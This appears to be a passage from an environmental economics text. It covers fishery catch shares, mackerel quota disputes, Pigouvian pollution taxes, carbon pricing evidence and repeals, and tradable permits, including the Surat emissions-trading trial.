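In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) tested whether quota shares also protect fish stocks. They used catch records for 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted individual transferable quotas. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its highest on record. By 2003, about 27 percent of the fisheries without such quotas had collapsed, roughly twice the share among those with them. They estimated that if every fishery had adopted the quotas in 1970, 9 percent would have collapsed by 2003.

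Quotas may look effective partly because better-run fisheries adopted them. New Zealand, Iceland and Australia introduced them early, and all three also had fishery scientists, coastguards and courts that worked. To account for this, Costello and colleagues compared fisheries within the same ecosystems and groups of species, and matched adopters with similar non-adopters. They got much the same result. But matching can only account for measured differences, and nobody had measured how strictly the 11,135 fisheries were policed. They also judged fisheries by catch, which can fall because a government has cut the limit to let fish recover.

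Studies of the fish stocks have been less encouraging. Cindy Chu's *Thirty Years Later* (2009) examined 20 stocks under individual quotas and found that twelve grew after the change and eight kept shrinking. Timothy Essington (2010) compared 15 North American fisheries before and after they adopted catch shares. The main effect was that catches and fishing rates varied less from year to year, but the stocks were not larger on average. This fits the halibut case, where the catch limit protected the fish and the shares protected the fishermen's income. Shares may still help the stock indirectly, since an owner with a permanent percentage of the catch has a reason to support a lower total this year.

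The evidence on the race to fish is much firmer. In *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) paired each of 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that had not, and compared how landings were spread over the year before and after adoption. Fishing seasons lengthened under catch shares relative to the paired fisheries. A general improvement in American management can't explain this, because each pair went through the same years, but the fisheries that adopted shares may still have differed from their partners in ways the pairing missed.

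### Who paid for the quotas

Governments mostly gave the first quotas away to boat owners in proportion to past catches. Alaska's halibut crews, who had done the same dangerous work, got none, and a deckhand who wanted to become an owner now had to buy quota as well as a boat.

With fewer boats, fisheries also need fewer crew. When the Bering Sea crab fisheries adopted quotas in 2005, many crew members lost their places at once, though total hours worked stayed roughly the same because those who remained worked longer seasons (Abbott, Garber-Yonts and Wilen, 2010). Many who stayed earned much more over a year, but crews' pay per pound of crab fell. In British Columbia, owners of halibut quota could stop fishing and lease it out. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Pinkerton and Edwards (2009) estimated that by the mid-2000s most of the quota was leased, and that the lease took around 70 percent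 or more of what the fish sold for, leaving the rest for the working skipper and crew.

Quota sales also hurt small ports. Carothers, Lew and Sepez (2010), in *Fishing Rights and Small Communities*, found that residents of Alaska's small, remote fishing communities were more likely to sell halibut quota than to buy it. The sellers chose to sell and were paid, but their neighbours at the fuel dock and the processing plant got nothing from the sales. Alaska slowed the process by capping how much quota one owner could hold and requiring most later buyers to be on board when their fish were caught.

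Nearly all these losses are pecuniary, and by most accounts the fisheries as a whole produced more. But quota owners kept most of the gain from stopping the race. A government could have stopped it just as well by auctioning the quotas or giving some to crews and villages.

### The world's stocks

The United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) classifies a stock as overfished when it is below 80 percent of the size that gives the largest sustainable catch. In the example above, that threshold is 40 percent of the unfished stock, and four or more fleets would push the stock below it.

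The FAO estimated in its 2026 report that 62.4 percent of marine stocks were at sustainable levels in 2023, down from 64.5 percent in 2021, according to Down To Earth's *India world's number two fish producer, tops inland catches*. Almost 38 percent were therefore overfished, up from about 10 percent in 1974. The FAO attributed part of the latest fall to changes in its methods, so the two-point drop may exaggerate the decline, but the long-term trend doesn't depend on that drop.

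Large stocks are more often sustainable than small ones, so the sustainable share is higher when weighted by catch, at 72.6 percent of landings. The FAO's 2025 review had a higher figure, 77.2 percent, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Historic FAO report offers clearest ever picture of global marine fish stocks*, though the same changes in method may affect the comparison.

The share of fish stocks at sustainable levels varies far more between regions than from year to year. All 15 stocks monitored in the Antarctic are at sustainable levels, against 58 of 127 in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Science Africa's *Overexploitation Depleting Fish Stocks, Sustainable Management Crucial* reports that in the 2025 review, more than 85 percent of stocks were sustainably fished off Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific coast of North America, while more than half were overfished off north-west Africa.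 Wyke, who writes for the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, takes the contrast as proof that management works. It is good evidence, but rich countries with few fishers per mile of coast also find their fisheries easier to manage.

### Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic

No single government can divide up the catch of north-east Atlantic mackerel, because the fish pass through the waters of the United Kingdom, Norway, the European Union, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland, and through international waters where Russian boats catch them. Every autumn, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, advises these governments how much they can safely take in total. For years, most of them agreed on a total and divided it, but then the mackerel spread north-west. Iceland's landings rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 in 2008,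 and the Faroese catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. The old shares no longer matched where the fish were, and the governments have not managed to agree on new ones that include everybody.

Since 2010 each has therefore set its own quota or joined a deal with some of the others. The figures below, in thousands of tonnes, come from ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025).

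| Year | Scientific advice | Sum of declared quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 86% |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 12% |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32% |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21% |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (estimate) | 31% |

Skippers as a group mostly stayed within the quotas, or close to them, but the quotas added up to too much. From 2010 to 2025, catches exceeded the advised level by 39 percent on average. In the model, seven equal fleets acting separately would make a combined 44 percent of the profit that a single owner could make. That figure illustrates the problem but is not an estimate for mackerel, because the governments involved are neither equal nor pure profit-seekers.

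The spawning stock fell from 12.9 million tonnes in 2014 to an estimated 2.7 million in 2025, below the 3.07 million that ICES uses as its danger line. The quotas do not account for all of this decline. In ICES's revised assessment, the rate of fishing was below the best long-run rate in every year from 2009 to 2021, yet the stock halved between 2014 and 2021. Far fewer young fish were joining it, with the number of two-year-olds falling from 26.6 billion in 2012 to 2.7 billion in 2023. The governments failed to cut catches as the young fish dwindled. Their fleets took more than a million tonnes in every year from 2014 to 2023 except 2019, and from 2022 the rate of fishing was too high even on the revised figures.

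For 2026, ICES advised catching no more than 174,357 tonnes of mackerel, 70 percent less than its previous advice. In December 2025 the United Kingdom, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes and gave themselves 79.45 percent of it, as Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing* reports. The deal left out the EU and Greenland. ICES had estimated that a catch of 299,010 tonnes would leave a 57 percent chance of the stock being below the danger line in 2027, compared with 50 percent if governments followed its advice.

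The EU had at first followed the advice and cut its quota. When it failed to persuade its neighbours to do the same, its ministers reversed the cut and raised the quota to match their rivals', according to Black Belt News Network. In the fishery model, a fleet whose rivals expand does best to shrink a little, so this year's catch can't fully explain the increase. Past catches also count when governments argue over future shares. The EU's fishing industry complained that the four-party deal rewarded countries that had set themselves inflated quotas, while boats with a record of restraint lost out. If governments settle shares that way, a country that holds back catches less now and gets a smaller share in every later year.

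The 2026 catch was expected to reach about 400,000 tonnes, more than twice what ICES had advised, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026). Even so, ICES's next assessment, at the end of September 2026, put the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes and doubled the advised catch for 2027 to 352,938 tonnes. Ian Gatt, who chairs a group of Scottish mackerel catchers and processors, said this vindicated the governments' decision for 2026 (Rebecca Strong, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, 2026). But the governments were lucky, because ICES's estimate for 2025 ranged from 2.0 to 3.8 million tonnes and a revision of this size could have gone either way. The advised catch for 2027 is also still 11 percent below what the boats were expected to take in 2026.

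The governments have been better at agreeing to limit an outsider's catch than their own. Russia gave itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes for 2026, and in June the other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, voted to cap its catch there at 1,495 tonnes. Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) reports that members may not refuel Russian vessels that exceed the cap or take fish from them at sea, and that the EU, the United Kingdom and Iceland also closed their ports to them. The EU had turned vessels away by late August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). The method resembles the one Ostrom's villagers used, except that Russia had no part in making the rule and objected to it.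 Nobody applied a similar penalty to the four governments whose total was 72 percent above the advice.

In October 2026 the EU, Norway, the Faroe Islands, Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom met in London and accepted ICES's figure as the total mackerel catch for 2027, but they could not agree on how to divide it, according to *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*, a report by the Russian trade outlet Fishnews. They promised to resume talks on shares at the first opportunity. NEAFC then adopted the same total by majority vote, with a cap of 1,765 tonnes for Russia, which voted against. In November the countries that fish Atlantic yellowfin tuna also failed again to agree on shares, after 12 years of catches above the limit, according to Isabelle Bylett's *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (2026).

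## Pigouvian taxes on pollution

A tax on pollution doesn't require the polluters to agree on anything. The government charges for each unit of pollution, so each firm earns more by polluting less, whatever its rivals do. The countries that fish for mackerel, by contrast, had to agree on who would catch less, and they could not.

In the river example, the charge of 30 per batch makes treatment the dominant strategy instead of dumping. The owner who treats waste out of conscience no longer loses money by doing so, because a rival that dumps now has higher costs.

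When the mills' costs differ, the charge also determines which of them treat their waste. Suppose treatment costs 4 at the first mill, 8 at the second and so on up to 40 at the tenth. Facing a charge of 30, the seven mills with costs of 28 or less treat their waste, spending 112 to prevent 210 of harm to the households. The other three pay the charge and dump, and by Coase's standard they should, because treating their waste would cost more than the harm it does. The net gain is 98, compared with 80 if the government ordered all ten mills to treat. To set the charge, the government has to know the harm but not any mill's costs.

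The three mills that still dump pay 90 to the treasury, and the households get none of it unless the government decides to pay them. Economists usually advise against paying each household for its damage, because that can weaken its incentive to avoid the damage. Coase gave the example of farmers who keep planting beside a railway, where sparks can burn their crops, because they are sure of compensation.

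### Why the tax has to change the last unit

A tax on profits would not stop the mills from dumping waste in the river. If the government took half of each mill's profit, an owner would still keep 5 more by dumping than by treating the waste, so all ten would dump.

The Cournot market from the section on pollution works the same way. Its five firms, which for now cannot clean up, each made 16.7 units and a profit of 278, and together did 3,333 of harm to bystanders. The output that maximizes a firm's profit also maximizes half of that profit, so a 50 percent profits tax leaves each firm making 16.7 units. Each firm's owners keep 139 instead of 278, and the harm to bystanders stays at 3,333. A fixed yearly fee also leaves output and harm unchanged, unless it is high enough to make some firms close.

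A tax of t on each unit does change output. A firm's margin is now a − Q − c − t, so by the same reasoning as before it expands until q = a − c − t − Q. With N identical firms, total output is Q = N(a − c − t)/(N + 1). The best output, counting the harm e, is a − c − e. Setting the two equal gives

N(a − c − t) = (N + 1)(a − c − e),

and solving for t gives the correct tax:

t = e − (a − c − e)/N.

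The tax equals the harm per unit minus each firm's share of the socially best output. That share equals the firm's existing markup, so the tax is lower when there are fewer firms.

With a − c = 100 and e = 40, the correct tax for five firms is 28 per unit. Without the tax, the profit on a firm's last unit just offset the lower price on its other units. With the tax, that last unit loses the firm 28, so the firm cuts back. Each firm ends up making 12 units, which brings total output to the optimal 60 and reduces the harm to 2,400. No firm has to trust the others to cut back. If the other four kept making 16.7 units each, the fifth would cut its own output even further, to 2.7.

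### Buchanan's objection

James Buchanan's 1969 article criticized the habit of setting the tax equal to the harm without considering how many firms are in the market. The table compares that rule with the correct tax. Net gain is calculated as before, with the tax revenue counted as a gain to the public.

| Sellers | Correct tax | Net gain, no tax | Net gain, tax of 40 | Net gain, correct tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
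| 1 | −20 | 1,750 | 1,350 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,778 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 28 | 1,528 | 1,750 | 1,800 |
| Perfect competition | 40 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

A monopolist already makes too little without a tax, 50 units instead of 60. A tax equal to the harm cuts output to 30 and leaves society 400 worse off. The correct policy is a subsidy of 20 per unit, even though the product harms people. With two firms, society is also better off with no tax than with the full tax. With three, the two options are equally bad, and with four or more the full tax is better. Buchanan concluded that the textbook tax was safe only where firms compete.

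His objection is correct if firms can cut pollution only by making less. Suppose again that a firm can remove all the harm for 15 a unit, and that the government charges 40 for each unit's pollution and nothing for the unit itself. Every firm then cleans up, because 15 is less than 40. The monopolist's output falls from 50 to 42.5, which hurts buyers, but the harm from pollution disappears and the net gain rises from 1,750 to 2,709. With five firms, the net gain rises from 1,528 to 3,512, about twice what the best tax on output can achieve.

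For this to work, the charge has to fall on the smoke, because a firm that pays 28 on each unit it sells, clean or dirty, has no reason to clean any of them. Plott, in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, complained that Pigou and nearly all later economists had put the tax on the product, which he called fundamentally incorrect except under restrictive conditions. Taxing the smoke also leaves more room for error in estimating the harm. In the example, any charge above 15 makes every firm clean up, so a government that guessed the harm at 20 or at 90 would get the same result.

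### When new firms can enter

The formula assumes a fixed number of firms. If anyone can enter by paying a fixed cost, such as the cost of a plant, firms will keep entering until the last one only just covers that cost. Each new firm takes part of its sales from the others, so the industry pays for more plants than it needs.

Suppose each firm in the example has a fixed cost of 100. Without a tax, nine firms enter and make 10 units each, and the net gain after fixed costs is 450. A tax of 40 reduces the number of firms to five, each still making 10 units, and raises the net gain to 1,250. No other tax on output does better by itself. So with free entry, the best tax in this example equals the harm, and Buchanan's discount no longer applies.

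That result depends on the straight-line demand curve. If the price instead falls more steeply as the industry sells more, a tax has a further benefit. As output shrinks, each extra unit lowers the price by less, so each surviving firm produces more and fewer plants serve the market. The best tax is then higher than the harm. Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas proved in *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure* that this can happen, and proposed combining a licence fee with a tax below the harm. In the example, a licence fee of 500 and a tax of 10 would keep the market to two firms making 30 units each. The net gain would be 1,600, because the country would pay for two plants instead of five.

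Governments seldom know the shape of the demand curve, let alone the fixed costs of firms that have not yet entered the market. The models are more useful as a warning that a tax on output can be too high or too low, and as a reason to tax the pollution itself.

### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

In 1992, Sweden began taxing emissions of nitrogen oxides, gases from burning fuel that cause smog and acid rain. Operators of large boilers and power plants had to measure their emissions and pay 40 kronor per kilogram, at a time when most countries charged nothing. The rate rose to 50 kronor in 2008. The government returns almost all the money to the same plants, in proportion to the energy each produces.

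If the plants together emit 300 kilograms per gigawatt-hour of energy, a plant that makes 100 gigawatt-hours gets back 1.2 million kronor. If it emits 20 tonnes, it pays 0.8 million and comes out 0.4 million ahead. If it emits 40 tonnes, it pays 1.6 million and loses 0.4 million. Either way, cutting one more kilogram saves it nearly 40 kronor. The cut also shrinks the refund pool, but a couple of hundred plants share that loss. With only two equal plants, the smaller refund would cancel half of the saving.

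Lena Höglund-Isaksson and Thomas Sterner, who studied the charge for the OECD, reported that the share of plants with equipment to cut nitrogen oxides rose from 7 percent in 1992 to 62 percent a year later. Emissions per unit of energy roughly halved over the first fifteen years, but total emissions fell by much less because the plants were producing far more energy. The charge wasn't the only cause of the reductions, since many plants also had emission limits in their operating permits.

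The refund explains part of that last result. A plant that produces more energy gets a larger refund, so the charge encourages cleaner boilers without making energy expensive. This is a drawback if the country would be better off using less energy, but it is closer to an advantage in a market with few sellers, because they already hold back output.

The refund also let Sweden set a high rate. Katrin Millock, Céline Nauges and Sterner compared the Swedish charge in 2004 with the French tax on the same gases, whose rate was about a hundredth of Sweden's. A Swedish plant of average cleanliness pays nothing on balance and cleaner plants make money, so the industry had no united interest in abolishing the charge.

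### What carbon taxes have achieved

Sweden also has one of the oldest and highest carbon taxes. It began in 1991 at about $30 per tonne of carbon dioxide and had reached about $140 by 2017, mostly on motor fuel and heating. In *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, Andersson (2019) estimated what Sweden's transport emissions would have been without the tax, using a weighted blend of other rich countries whose transport emissions had followed the same path before 1990. Afterwards, Sweden's emissions were almost 11 percent lower than the blend's. Sweden had started to charge value-added tax on motor fuel at about the same time, and he attributed about 6 of the 11 points to the carbon tax.

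Andersson's blend of comparison countries gave Denmark a heavy weight, but Denmark soon had a carbon tax too. Without Denmark, and with a method that accounts for each year's fuel use depending on the previous year's, the estimated effect of the carbon tax is 7.7 percent. The same approach gives only 2.4 percent for Norway's transport emissions, an estimate that could be due to chance, and no clear result for Sweden's total emissions. The effect on Swedish drivers is fairly solid, but it may not hold in other countries.

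Andersson also found that drivers cut back three times as much in response to the carbon tax as to an equal change in the price of petrol. One reason, he told the American Economic Association, is that people expect a tax to last, whereas a high petrol price may fall again next week. A household that expects petrol to stay expensive has a reason to buy a smaller car or move closer to work.

The widest survey, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024), pooled 80 studies of 21 carbon tax and tradable permit schemes. Each study compared emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the scheme. Emissions were significantly lower in 17 of the 21 schemes. The average cut was 10.4 percent, or 6.8 percent after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results.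 The cut from British Columbia's carbon tax, which began in 2008, was 5.4 percent. These effects are larger than those in an earlier, much-cited review, which put the effect of carbon pricing at between nothing and 2 percent, but 46 percent of the pooled studies had designs with a medium or high risk of bias.

Schemes with higher prices did not cut emissions by more. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues did not conclude that price is irrelevant, because nearly all the variation in price was between countries, and a country with old coal plants and few other climate policies can cut a lot at a low price. Within any one country, a higher price should still cut more. Studies of fuel use find that a 1 percent rise in price reduces purchases by 0.31 to 0.85 percent in the long run. Schemes that had been running for longer also cut emissions by more. Fewer than ten studies covered schemes with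 an average price above $30 a tonne, so there is little direct evidence about prices as high as the harm each tonne does.

### How far prices fall short of the harm

According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), 87 carbon taxes and permit systems cover just over 29 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, at an average price of nearly $21 per tonne. The average over all emissions, including those with no price, is about $6 per tonne.

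Economists call the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide the social cost of carbon, and their estimates vary widely. *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) cites a database of about 11,500 estimates with a median of $103 and a mean of $165. Less than 0.5 percent of the world's emissions are priced above $100, mostly in the Nordic countries, Switzerland and Uruguay. Prices of $65 to $90 in much of western Europe cover about 5 percent. Most other schemes charge less than $10, which adds no more than 2 percent to the price of petrol. Even $100 would add only about 15 percent, and oil prices often move by that much in an ordinary year.

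The World Bank reports that carbon prices have doubled in ten years and that revenue has risen from less than $30 billion in 2016 to more than $107 billion in 2025. India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam have recently added schemes, according to Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record 107bln in 2025*. Even if the average price kept doubling every ten years, it would take more than twenty years to reach today's median estimate of the damage, and the schemes would still have to spread to the other 71 percent of emissions.

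Burning fuel does harm beyond its carbon emissions. In *Underpriced and Overused*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Black, Celniak and colleagues (2025) compared fuel prices in 170 countries with what prices would be if they also covered the harm. The researchers valued climate damage at $85 a tonne and added deaths from air pollution and, for road fuel, congestion, accidents and road wear. The shortfall was $6.7 trillion in 2024, or 5.8 percent of world output, with about three quarters due to air pollution and climate change.

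Coal has the widest gap between its price and its full cost. In India, Australia and several other countries, a gigajoule of coal costs less than $3.50 to supply and does about $8 of climate damage when burned. In 21 of the 25 countries compared in detail, the price of coal was less than half of what it should be. Taxes that closed the gap for all fuels would prevent an estimated 1.1 million early deaths a year by 2035 and cut carbon dioxide emissions to 46 percent below their expected level.

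These totals depend on debatable judgements. Black and colleagues put a lower value on the risk of death in poorer countries, as economists often do because people there can pay less to avoid it. This is why they estimate the damage from coal smoke at only $3 to $6 per gigajoule in India, even though many people breathe it there, and at more than $15 in the United Kingdom. Valuing every death equally would make India's shortfall much larger. But they also acknowledge that congestion charges would deal with traffic better than a petrol tax, so not all of the $6.7 trillion justifies raising fuel prices.

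### Harm that is hard to measure

To tax pollution by the unit, a government has to know how much is emitted. This is easy for carbon dioxide, because the amount released depends almost entirely on the carbon in the fuel. A government can therefore tax coal, oil and gas as they enter the economy, without measuring emissions at each chimney. Emissions of soot and nitrogen oxides depend on the boiler, the filters and how well the operator runs them, so Sweden could tax these pollutants only by requiring meters. The charge did not cover small boilers because meters cost too much for them.

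Black and colleagues suggest a way round this for countries that can't monitor emissions from chimneys. The government taxes coal as though every plant were dirty, then gives a refund to any plant that can prove it is cleaner. Measuring is then up to the firm, which knows more about its emissions than the government does and now has a reason to reveal them.

A pollution tax fails when nobody outside the firm knows there is anything to measure. For decades, no government could have taxed DuPont's releases of C8, because the company's managers kept what they knew about the chemical to themselves. A tax works best on familiar harms from many similar sources, rather than on an unfamiliar chemical from a single plant.

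The harm is also hard to price. William Baumol and Wallace Oates proposed in 1971 that governments stop trying to estimate the damage, choose an acceptable level of pollution, and raise the charge until firms reach it. The tax would then no longer equal the harm, but the mills that can treat their waste most cheaply would still be the ones to do so. Uncertainty about the right carbon price also does little to justify present prices, since $21 is far below nearly all the central estimates.

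### Production that moves abroad

A government can tax only the firms in its jurisdiction. Suppose that three of the five Cournot firms are at home and two are abroad, and only the home firms pay the tax of 28. The home firms' combined output falls from 50 to 8, while the foreign firms' output rises from 33.3 to 61.3. This increase replaces two thirds of the output that the home firms cut.

How much this matters depends on where the harm falls. If the pollution is smoke, harm to bystanders at home falls from 2,000 to 320, while harm to those abroad rises from 1,333 to 2,453. If it is carbon dioxide, which does the same damage wherever it is emitted, total harm falls by 560, compared with 933 under a tax on all five.

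Governments know this, and they tax firms that compete abroad more lightly. Sweden cut its carbon tax on manufacturers to a quarter of the normal rate in 1993. Long and Soubeyran modeled two governments whose firms sell in the same market. A country with only a few exporters does best to tax them at less than the cost of the harm they cause, because lower costs let them take sales from foreign rivals. If the rivals' pollution also drifts across the border, the country has a further reason to tax its own firms lightly, since every sale they win reduces the foreign output that pollutes it. Each government then keeps its tax low for much the same reason that a firm skips abatement.

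The example exaggerates what happens in practice, because it leaves out shipping costs, long contracts and the expense of building a new plant. A 2022 study by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no evidence that multinational companies had moved emissions out of Europe because of its permit system. But permits were cheap for most of the years they studied, and the industries most exposed to foreign rivals got theirs free. Since January 2026 the European Union has also applied a carbon charge to imported steel, cement and a few other goods, which removes part of the advantage of producing elsewhere.

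### Who fights a tax

John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick knew in the nineteenth century that private business could harm outsiders, but according to Medema (2020) they hesitated to recommend state action because it might do more harm than it prevented. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why state action is often hard to get at all. A successful campaign against a tax benefits every firm in the industry, and a successful campaign for it benefits everyone the tax would protect, whether or not they contributed. Everyone is therefore tempted to free-ride, leaving others to pay for the campaign. A small group with a lot at stake can overcome this, because a single member may gain enough to pay for the campaign alone.

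The tax of 28 on five firms costs each of them 134 in profit. If a campaign to defeat the tax costs 100, any one firm would gain by paying for all of it. The bystanders gain 933 in total, more than the 669 that the firms lose, but if there are a thousand bystanders, each gains less than 1, and none of them will pay for a campaign to defend the tax. The buyers lose the most, 1,672 in total, but they have as little reason to organise as the bystanders.

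Australia's carbon price fits this account fairly well. It began in July 2012 at 23 Australian dollars a tonne and applied to a few hundred large emitters. Mining and manufacturing associations had formed an alliance against it in 2011 and announced an advertising campaign that reportedly cost 10 million dollars. The government had tried to win over both groups that stood to lose, with free permits for exporters and with tax cuts and higher pensions for households. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, won the election of September 2013 after promising to repeal the tax, and Parliament repealed it in July 2014. The few studies of its effect are too weak to show what it achieved.

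The industry's money can't explain everything, though. Before the 2010 election, Prime Minister Julia Gillard had said there would be no carbon tax under a government she led, and her opponents kept reminding voters of it. The advertisements that firms paid for could work only if a majority of voters were willing to listen.

Canada's repeal is harder to reconcile with Olson's argument. The federal fuel charge began in 2019 and applied to petrol, diesel and heating gas in provinces without an equivalent charge. By 2024 it was 80 Canadian dollars a tonne, or about 18 cents on a litre of petrol. The government returned about 90 percent of the money to households in payments that did not depend on their fuel use, and Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer found that most households got back more than they paid. Large industrial plants paid a separate carbon price. In March 2025 the new prime minister,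 Mark Carney, set the consumer charge to zero from April, as H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* records, and kept the industrial price. British Columbia ended its own consumer tax on the same day.

Millions of motorists, each with little at stake, got rid of their charge while the firms were stuck with theirs, which is the opposite of what Olson's argument implies. This was partly because the motorists did not have to organise. The Conservative Party had campaigned for years to "axe the tax", and voters who agreed needed only to turn up on election day. Olson's argument is about campaigns that people have to fund, and it applies less to a cause that a party takes up because it wins votes.

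Firms also had less reason to fight the industrial charge because their total bills were small. A plant paid only on emissions above a benchmark tied to its output, but, as with the Swedish refund, it still faced the full price on its last tonne.

Motorists, by contrast, saw the charge every time they bought petrol and hardly noticed the rebate. In a survey study published in 2022, Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found that Canadians tended to underestimate their rebates, and that telling them the true amount did not increase support for the policy. Olson's account of free-riding does explain why few people spoke up for the charge. Those who gain most from lower emissions live all over the world or are not yet born, and Canada produces less than 2 percent of global emissions.

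The repeals may also weaken the remaining carbon taxes. If Andersson is right that drivers respond strongly to a carbon tax because they expect it to last, drivers who have seen one repealed after an election have less reason to buy a different car in response to another.

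## Limits on total pollution with tradable permits

A carbon tax sets the price of emitting a tonne and lets firms decide how much to emit. A government can instead limit total emissions and let firms set the price by trading permits, each a right to emit a fixed amount. It fines any firm that emits more than its permits cover. Economists call this system cap-and-trade. The quotas that ended the race for halibut work the same way.

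Suppose Upper Mill and Lower Mill each produce two batches of dirty water a year. Treating a batch costs Upper Mill 8 and Lower Mill 36. The government limits the total dumped in the river to two batches and gives each mill a permit for one. If they couldn't trade, each would treat one batch, at a combined cost of 44. But Lower Mill would pay up to 36 for a second permit, and Upper Mill would sell its own for anything above 8. If they agree on 20, Upper Mill treats both its batches for 16 and gains 4 overall instead of losing 8. Lower Mill dumps both its batches and pays 20 instead of 36. The river still receives two batches, but treating the other two costs 16 instead of 44.

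If the government had given both permits to Lower Mill, the same mill would have treated the same batches, but Upper Mill would have paid the 16 itself. As in Coase's article, the allocation affects who pays but not who cleans up, provided that trading costs little.

The Canadian economist John Dales set out the idea of tradable pollution permits in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968). It combines Pigou's price on harm with Coase's legal rights that holders can sell. Dumping has a price because it uses up a permit that the mill could have sold. The government chooses the total amount of pollution, so the households downstream don't have to bargain. Dales pointed out that conservation groups could buy permits and leave them unused, though each household would rather others paid for this.

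A limit also changes what an owner achieves by treating her waste for the neighbours' sake. If she sells her spare permit, another mill dumps in her place, so the river gets cleaner only if she keeps the permit unused.

### Fixing the price or fixing the total

In the earlier example of ten river mills, treatment costs run from 4 to 40 and harm is 30 per batch. If the government issues three permits, the seven mills with the lowest costs treat their waste, just as they did under a charge of 30. The two policies differ when the government has misjudged the mills' costs. The table shows what happens if treatment costs half or twice as much as expected. Net gain is the harm prevented minus the cost of treatment.

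| Cost of treatment | Batches dumped, charge of 30 | Net gain | Batches dumped, three permits | Net gain | Permit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 3 | 98 | 3 | 98 | 28–32 |
| Half | 0 | 190 | 3 | 154 | 14–16 |
| Double | 7 | 42 | 3 | −14 | 56–64 |

The charge does better here because every batch does the same harm. If the river could absorb three batches but a fourth would kill the fish, seven batches would be a disaster and permits would be the safer choice. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows that, in general, a limit is better when the harm from one more unit rises faster than the cost of preventing it, and a charge is better when the cost rises faster. A government can also combine the two by issuing permits and keeping their price between a floor and a ceiling.

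### The Surat trial

The best evidence on permits comes from Surat, a textile city of 7 million people in the Indian state of Gujarat. Indian rules require a plant to install filters and keep the soot in its flue gas below a fixed concentration. Inspectors visit occasionally to check compliance. They can have a plant closed, but they rarely do because the penalty is so severe, and routine violators usually escape punishment. Nearly every plant in the Surat sample had the filters, but about 30 percent still broke the limit.

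In *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (2025), Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested a permit market that they had helped Gujarat's pollution board design. They first proposed the idea to Indian regulators in 2010, and the market opened in 2019. Much of the time in between was spent working out how to measure emissions. An inspector's half-hour sample gives the concentration of soot in the gas, but running a market requires knowing how many kilograms each plant emits in a month. India had no technical standard for continuous monitors until 2013, and there were few firms to install and maintain them.

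In an earlier randomised trial, installing monitors alone did not reduce plants' emissions, because the law accepted only samples taken in person as grounds for a penalty. A permit market can also fail without monitors. Chile once tried to limit soot with permits, but it could not measure emissions, so it issued permits for boiler capacity instead. Plants got no credit for running their filters or burning cleaner fuel, and the market eventually closed.

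In Surat, the board ordered 318 large coal-burning plants to install monitors. It randomly assigned 162 of them to the market and left the other 156 under the old rules. A permit covered one kilogram of particulates and was valid for one compliance period of four to six weeks. The board gave away 80 percent of the permits in proportion to boiler capacity and auctioned the other 20 percent. It bought back spare permits at 5 rupees and sold extra ones at 100, which kept the price within that range. Every plant had to leave a deposit, from which the board took 200 rupees for each kilogram that the plant's permits did not cover. If a monitor stopped reporting, the board filled the gap with a high estimate, so plants gained nothing by switching monitors off.

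The trial ran for ten compliance periods between September 2019 and April 2021, with a break for the Covid lockdown. In the first period, two plants held too few permits. One had emitted 4,716 kilograms but held permits for only 1,456, and it had not paid its deposit. The board closed it for two weeks, until it paid a penalty of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost.

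After that, almost every plant obeyed. Over the whole trial, plants in the market held enough permits 99 percent of the time, whereas only 66 percent of the same plants had met the concentration limit beforehand. These figures measure compliance with two different rules, not how clean the plants were. The 99 percent includes extra permits that the board gave to plants still closed after the lockdown. Without those permits, the figure is 97 percent.

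Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than those under the old rules, depending on how the researchers filled gaps in the monitors' data. Plants were assigned at random, so the two groups are unlikely to have differed much to begin with, a problem that usually weakens studies of permit markets. But the trial tested measured totals, automatic fines and trading together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. The board also cut the limit from 280 tonnes a month to 170, after better data showed that the first limit was too loose and low permit prices showed that cutting emissions was cheap.

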